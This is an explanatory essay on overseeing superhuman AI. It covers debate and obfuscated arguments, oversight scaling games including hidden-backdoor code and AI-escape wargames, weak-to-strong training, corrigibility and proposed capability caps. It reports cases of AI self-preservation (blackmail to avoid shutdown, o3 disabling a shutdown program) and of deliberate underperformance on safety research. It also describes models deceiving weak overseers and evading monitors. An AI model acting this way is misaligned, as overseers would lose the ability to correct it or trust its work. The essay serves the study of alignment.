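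The plan by Shah and colleagues covers a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves superintelligence for later. They consider this acceptable because they expect no sudden jumps in ability as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Developers could then test each safety method on a slightly weaker system before they had to rely on it. If AI research speeds up, though, developers might have very little time between tests.

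### When nobody can tell good work from bad

People watching AlphaGo usually can't tell whether a particular move is good, but the final score shows who won. Most work has no final score, or the result comes too late. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that writes a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, and a flaw might not cost the client anything for years.

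Human raters who can't follow an AI's answer may judge it by something they can see, such as its length, and training on their feedback then produces longer answers instead of better ones. Oversight also becomes harder, because a supervisor who can't find the flaw in a contract the AI drafted can't tell whether the AI put it there on purpose.

Genewein and colleagues describe a similar "evaluation problem" in measuring progress. Developers test models on questions whose answers people know or can check, and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general ability beyond that level. Developers could instead set an open-ended goal such as making scientific discoveries, but discoveries are rare, so the feedback would be slow and noisy. Designers of automated tests also look for behaviour they expect, so an AI under strong pressure to score well may find other behaviour that the test can't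 detect.

The evaluation problem could slow AI progress as well as make AI dangerous. If developers can't tell whether a change made a model better, they will struggle to improve it. That would in effect put a ceiling on abilities that nobody can check. A model might still become much better at mathematics or hacking, where the results are clear.

Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight" to deal with the problem. They want people to give feedback as good as they would give if they understood all the AI's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to think about it. In the contract example, a second AI could search for flaws and show the lawyers the few lines that matter.

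### How debate works

The second AI might also be wrong or dishonest, so someone has to check its criticism. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting the two AIs argue. Each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

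In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare everything about Alaska and Bali. The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

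Complexity theory suggests how much debate between AIs could help a human judge. A judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can answer questions in P unaided, and questions in NP if an AI supplies solutions to check. Irving and colleagues showed that if two AIs debate perfectly, and longer questions get more rounds, the same judge can answer any question in PSPACE, such as which player can force a win in a game of limited length.

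Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a huge question. Alice says how many primes there are below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion). The judge can't count them, but Alice must also give the number in each half of the range, and the judge can check that the two add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after 40 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check easily.

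Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since people are not algorithms and AIs don't play perfectly. In their only experiment, the judge was a weak image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59% to 89%.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

To win the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. The theorem guarantees that he knows by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit that limit.

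Suppose two debaters are asked whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but doesn't reveal any factors. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the range where one would have to be, and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Someone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and factoring numbers that large is far beyond anything anyone has managed.

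Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes and colleagues encountered it in 2020 when they had people debate physics problems. If an argument has 100 steps and only one is wrong, a debater who has to guess which step is wrong will usually pick a correct one. The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because many correct arguments are long.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one of Bob's probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the two statements a probability of 50%. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she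 can't show that he is wrong, and she loses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to a dishonest Alice's wins against her on average. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is "stable", which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all be right isn't stable, because slightly lowering the probability of each step makes the conclusion much less likely. The judge would reject such an argument even if it were correct. This makes the method safer, but a developer could not use it to train an AI on problems that only have unstable arguments. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

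Debate may also work poorly for knowledge that an AI can't put into words, because the AI could be right without having any chain of reasoning for a judge to follow. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that when systems such as AlphaFold seem to solve NP-hard problems, they have probably learned something about the particular cases that nature produces. Smith's "cloud laws" would be knowledge of this kind.

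### Debate in practice

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a simple form of debate in which one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges. Adding the critic made the judge much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what it said instead of just summarising it. Extra rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

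One of the successful judges could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%. So debate can work across a wide gap in ability, at least when the answers are as easy to check as code and logic puzzles. Shah and colleagues report weaker results from earlier studies. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate did not significantly improve on asking the judge directly.

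AI companies don't seem to rely on debate yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using such methods in production. Debate could also reward the wrong thing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters can pursue hidden aims while making only honest, permitted statements.

In principle, debate could work however large the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge, as long as the debaters are well matched. It should fail once the judge can't recognise a flaw even after someone has pointed it out. *Returning to ARC* says that nobody knows when this will happen, and that monitoring and control methods could all fail at about the same point, possibly before AI is broadly superhuman.

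### Measuring how oversight weakens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the gap grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape detection or deceive an overseer. They compared each model's skill in each role with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against a model rated 400 points higher, whose answer people would prefer to the overseer's about ten times out of eleven.

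| Game | The overseer's job | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the overseer did barely better than guessing in debate and usually lost the other games. Debate had by far the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, better models were better judges, and being a better debater did little to help a model mislead them.

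These figures come from trend lines, and the games are crude. The models practiced deception only because they were told to. In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mostly because their faulty programs ran properly, and they were no better at hiding the fault. Still, the estimates give reason to doubt that an overseer can handle a gap of several hundred points in one step.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

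Another approach is to accept that human feedback will be flawed and hope that the model learns what people meant. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answers when they differed from the weak model's, it did about as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation.

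The result was striking because GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page. But the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what alignment needs. On that task, GPT-4 closed only about a tenth of the gap between its weak teacher's performance and its own performance when trained on correct data. GPT-4's earlier training had also included a great deal of human writing about the tasks, and such writing may not exist for tasks that no person can do.

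In 2024 Wenkai Yang and colleagues found a more worrying problem, which is that strong models given conflicting goals sometimes behaved well on questions the weak teacher understood and badly on questions it didn't. This got worse as the gap in ability between teacher and model grew, though training a model of intermediate ability first helped somewhat. Shah and colleagues prefer debate for now, because nobody understands generalisation well enough to guarantee that models will generalise in the right way. No one has found a gap at which supervision by a weak teacher stops working, but Yang's results suggest that it becomes less trustworthy as the gap grows and the need for it increases.

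### Whether trained values carry upward

If supervisors can't correct a superhuman system, it may need to keep the values it learned when they could still correct it. There is some evidence about whether values learned in one situation carry over to others.

Anthropic's older models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests. Its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

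They got the same improvement using 1/28 as much text, drawn from conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This model also did better on a separate, broader assessment than models trained on situations like the test. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs helped too, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote to describe the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. Together, the stories and documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

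Other results are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training can learn different values if they first read different descriptions of their intended character. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of reading about aligned or misaligned AIs tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason at length, and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

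These experiments mostly tested whether values carry over to a new situation, not to a much more capable system. At most, they checked whether the values survived further training that improved the model. Kutasov and colleagues found that the values survived, while OpenAI found that they mostly didn't. Neither test involved a gap anything like the one between people and a superintelligence, so nobody can say how large a gap would make trained values stop holding.

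Checking what values a model has is also getting harder. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, and hopes this research will also help developers anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

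### Small steps and large ones

Developers could try to avoid facing a large capability gap. They would align a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would help align a slightly more capable one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested oversight, and they use a model to show why the size of each step matters.

Suppose the overseer has an advantage of $a$ Elo points over an equally intelligent opponent, perhaps because it is easier to find a fault than to hide one. The total gap to cross is $D$ points, in $n$ equal steps, and skill at oversight rises in line with general ability. All the steps must succeed, so the overall chance of success is

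$$\left(\frac{1}{1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}}\right)^n$$

The table shows what happens when the total gap is 1,200 points.

| Number of steps | Size of each step | Success if the advantage is 400 points | Success if the advantage is 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 points | 1% | 9% |
| 3 | 400 points | 13% | 75% |
| 6 | 200 points | 19% | 83% |
| 12 | 100 points | 14% | 81% |

Crossing the capability gap in one step almost always fails. Smaller steps help a lot, though too many give the process more chances to go wrong. But splitting the gap into steps doesn't help if the overseer has no advantage. So delegation depends more on finding oversight methods that strongly favour the overseer than on finding the ideal number of steps.

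The formula is probably too optimistic, because it treats the steps as independent. A system that hid its bad intentions at one step would become the overseer at the next, and could let its successor do the same. Delegation can also fail when no system is scheming. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research, an early example of an assistant that can't be fully trusted with this job.

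Fast progress makes small steps harder to take. Between June and November 2026, the score of Anthropic's best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 12 points, about ten months' progress at the previous rate. A company that wanted to keep its steps small would have to stop and check its models more often, and its competitors might not do the same.

### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks developers should not build superhuman agents until they know how to make them safe. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would form theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would give probabilities instead of confident answers and would have no goals it could pursue by deceiving people.

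Such a system could help with research and act as a guard against harmful actions by ordinary AI agents. Before an agent took an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that it would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

A guard that predicts harm has to understand the agent's plans, and Bengio has said that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The Scientist AI will therefore probably fail as a guard once the agent is smarter, which could easily happen if companies spend far more on agents. When it is used only to answer questions, the Scientist AI doesn't have to be as smart as an agent. But its owner could turn it into something close to an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying out the answer. People could therefore still use the AI to seek power, even though the proposal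 makes it less likely to seek power for itself.

### An AI that accepts correction

If developers do build agents, they would like them to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues explained in 2015 why this is hard to achieve. An AI that values finishing its task more than being shut down has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch. If it values being shut down more, it has a reason to get people to press the switch. If it values both equally, it has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to keep the switch working.

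In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that an AI might let people switch it off if it was unsure what they wanted. In a simplified version of their argument, a robot has a plan that will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and a person can veto it. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is good, and the person judges such plans correctly 90% of the time. If the robot goes ahead without asking, it can expect to do 2 units of good. If it lets the person decide, it can expect to do 5, because the person will usually veto a bad plan.

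But if the robot is 95% sure, going ahead is worth 9 and letting the person decide is worth only 8.5. In this example, the robot does better by ignoring the person whenever its confidence is higher than the person's accuracy. Corrigibility that rests on the AI's respect for human judgment should therefore fail as soon as the AI has good reason to think it knows better, even if the gap is very small.

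Developers can instead train an AI to accept correction whatever it thinks of the person's judgment. Shah and colleagues suggest training models to check with the user before any important action that can't be undone, and to act cautiously after unexpectedly negative feedback. As with any other trained value, it's an open question whether this would last in a much more capable system. Current models don't always accept correction. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a program that was about to shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown.

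### The view that none of this is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that no current method could align a superintelligence. Developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and many different sets of goals would produce the same good behaviour. Natural selection, for instance, favoured people who had many descendants, and gave us a liking for sex and sweet food. When we became capable enough, we invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to find ways of satisfying its goals that no longer require what its developers wanted, or people at all.

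Yudkowsky and Soares also think that testing can't solve the problem. Every test has to be done on an AI that could not defeat humanity, since otherwise a failure would be fatal, but the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. They think this is the gap that matters, and that smaller increases in capability wouldn't remove it, because one of them would still produce the first AI that could defeat humanity. They therefore want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence.

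The comparison with evolution may be too pessimistic. Developers can, to some extent, read a model's thoughts, explain their aims to it and try again when they see what it is becoming, none of which was possible with natural selection. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that explaining the reasons for good behaviour helps that behaviour carry over to new situations. But Lindsey reports that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so developers may be losing part of this advantage.

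The argument about testing is harder to answer. Shah and colleagues would reply that if abilities grow gradually, an AI just below the danger point should behave much like one just above it. That may be true of its abilities, but an AI that can't take control has a reason to behave well even if its goals are bad, and it loses that reason once it can. Developers might still catch such an AI by examining its internal workings or offering it fake opportunities to take control, but they would have to be confident that it hadn't recognised the opportunities as fake.

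## Limits on capability set by agreement

If AI has no natural ceiling near human level, people could set one themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. OpenAI's leaders have instead proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability and raise that limit as safety methods improve.

### OpenAI's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

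*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports the view that AI would need limits even if it were perfectly aligned, and quotes the warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". People who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still accept or reject its advice, but they can't tell when they should reject it.

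Altman and Brockman also want to keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and they say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

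OpenAI's leaders were more definite about enforcement in 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, suggested an international agency that could inspect AI developers, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. They also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically what AI may do, though they didn't yet know how to organise this.

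### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring AI progress by perplexity, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss, and it depends on the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ that the model gives to the $n$ correct tokens in a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

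Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, the cube root of 64. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have 1. On OpenAI's own code, perplexity fell from about 2.7 with GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 with the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

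Pachocki had proposed this measure a week earlier. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. If he is right that later training mostly puts a good predictor to use, limiting how well a model predicts should also limit whatever a company builds from it. A company can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning turns the model into an agent.

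In early reactions collected by Mowshowitz, Cotra called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Another commenter thought it was much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit, because they can't tell from perplexity what a model just short of the limit will be able to do.

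### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and wants to work with other companies on shared measures. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it as a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

His figures support the first objection. Like o3, o1 has about the same loss as GPT-4o but scored much higher on a capability index (142.5 against 127), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). A limit on loss would have treated all three models the same.

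Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as the record for openly released reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate applies to them, particularly if companies under a cap put all their effort into the remaining ways to improve.

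Kaplan warns that more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Such training can reward tricks that supervisors fail to notice, so a badly chosen limit could slow AI down and still make it less safe.

Companies could game the measure by changing how they divide text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 760. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.76. If longer tokens reduced the count to 900, the average would be 0.84, even if the model predicted the passage equally well. That difference is about as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Kaplan also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results.

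An independent body could fix some of this by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the loss by the number of characters. A company could still leave that kind of text out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. But neither Pachocki nor OpenAI's leaders have said which other measurements would count or how much.

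### How much smarter than people

Perplexity also doesn't work for the limit Altman and Brockman want, which is relative to people, because models became better than people at predicting text years ago.

A combined index of abilities would be little better. Because AI's abilities are uneven, a model could stay below a limit on its average score while far exceeding people at designing viruses. Separate limits for dangerous abilities would be easier to define, since testers could compare a model with human experts on each one. But these limits would cover only the dangers that somebody had thought of.

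The limit also depends on which people AI is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use AI. A better AI makes those people more capable too, so each new model would help raise its own limit. Altman and Brockman's allowance for growing human abilities has the same loophole, unless they mean people working without AI.

It may be more practical to base the limits on what people can oversee. Altman and Brockman suggest something like this for the first limit, which would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers could hide faults in an AI's work and count how many its overseers found, much as Engels and colleagues did in their games. They would not have to compare overall intelligence. But Engels and colleagues found very different success rates in different games, so companies would have to agree on which kinds of oversight mattered. A model that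 recognised the test might also behave well only during it.

### Bans and limits on computing power

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories, who included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it.

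The statement sets an aim for governments but doesn't specify what they should measure. If superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task, a model that still miscounts coffee mugs is not superintelligent, even if it is dangerous. Inspectors would need a way to identify a project heading for superintelligence before it got there.

Researchers at MIRI addressed this problem in a draft treaty the following month. Countries that signed it would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and monitor runs of more than $10^{22}$. Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Running at full speed, a cluster of that size would take about a week to do $10^{22}$ operations and two years to do $10^{24}$, so a single unregistered cluster would be too slow for large training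 runs.

These limits don't require anyone to compare AI with people, and inspectors could check them because only a few companies make advanced chips and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. The European Union and California already use thresholds of $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ operations to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither forbids larger training runs. Training Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

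However, a fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, in five years $10^{24}$ operations will achieve what $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ achieve now, which is about half the number used to train Grok 4. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Compliance with that restriction would be far harder to verify, because a researcher can work out a new algorithm on a whiteboard. It would also restrict scientific freedom much more than a rule about data centres.

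### Speed limits

Governments could limit how quickly AI becomes more capable instead of limiting how capable it becomes. Ord lists several options, including a maximum increase in capability per month and compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels. One of his reasons for slowing progress is that if each model is much more capable than the last, society will have no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does.

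A monthly limit would need an agreed scale. For a chess program rated 2,000, a 10% increase in rating is 200 points, which more than triples its odds of beating a given opponent. A 10% increase in those odds is only about 17 points. Ord's suggestion that companies report their generation times avoids this problem, because inspectors can measure the time between one AI and its successor in days. He would especially like to know the times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. Companies might still disagree about what counts as a new generation if they updated a model continuously.

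In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and proposes a compulsory wait before a company can use its newest model to improve the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

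In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks in total and 90-day waits about a year and a half.

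The same wait has a bigger effect when progress is faster. A 14-day wait adds about 8% to a generation that takes six months, but doubles one that takes two weeks. So even a short wait could considerably slow the fastest part of an intelligence explosion. It would not limit how capable AI eventually became or the size of each step.

Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same sort of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Such evaluators could check when a company first used a model for research, which outsiders cannot know. They would be less help with a project that the company hid from them.

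### The case against caps

The simplest objection is that limits would delay the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer alone kills about ten million people a year, so delaying a cure by even a few months could lead to many more deaths.

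Amodei still supports slowing down, and his earlier reasoning suggests that doing so might do less harm than it seems. If experiments and clinical trials hold medicine back as much as he expected in 2024, delaying a model by six weeks should delay most cures by less than six weeks. A limit on general systems could also leave researchers free to build specialised ones like AlphaFold.

Competition between countries is a harder problem. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Limits that applied only to American companies could allow that to happen if they were strict enough. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) suggests the president has little interest in a closer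 partnership.

The United States instead has a voluntary accord between the president and six AI companies. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Altman has said that discussing perplexity could further the accord's goals. Companies might well honour a voluntary limit while they gave up little by doing so, but they would be more tempted to break it the larger the lead they could gain. Two rival governments would face the same temptation, and neither could safely accept a strict limit without a way to check whether the other was keeping to it.

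A cap could also lead to a sudden jump in capability. If companies kept buying chips and improving their methods under the cap, they could make several years' progress soon after it was raised. OpenAI's recent losses may be a small example, if they fell so quickly because the company was catching up. Oversight is least reliable across large gaps in ability, so anyone who imposes a cap would need to raise it in small steps.

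Finally, limits may be unnecessary if AI levels off by itself. A cap on capability set above the natural ceiling would never take effect, so it would impose little burden beyond the testing and inspections. A cap on computing power, however, would stop large training runs whether or not they could ever have produced a superintelligence, and governments would have to monitor data centres all over the world for as long as it lasted. Someone who thinks AI will probably stay near human level therefore has much less reason to oppose a cap on capability than a cap on computing power, although computing power is far easier to verify.
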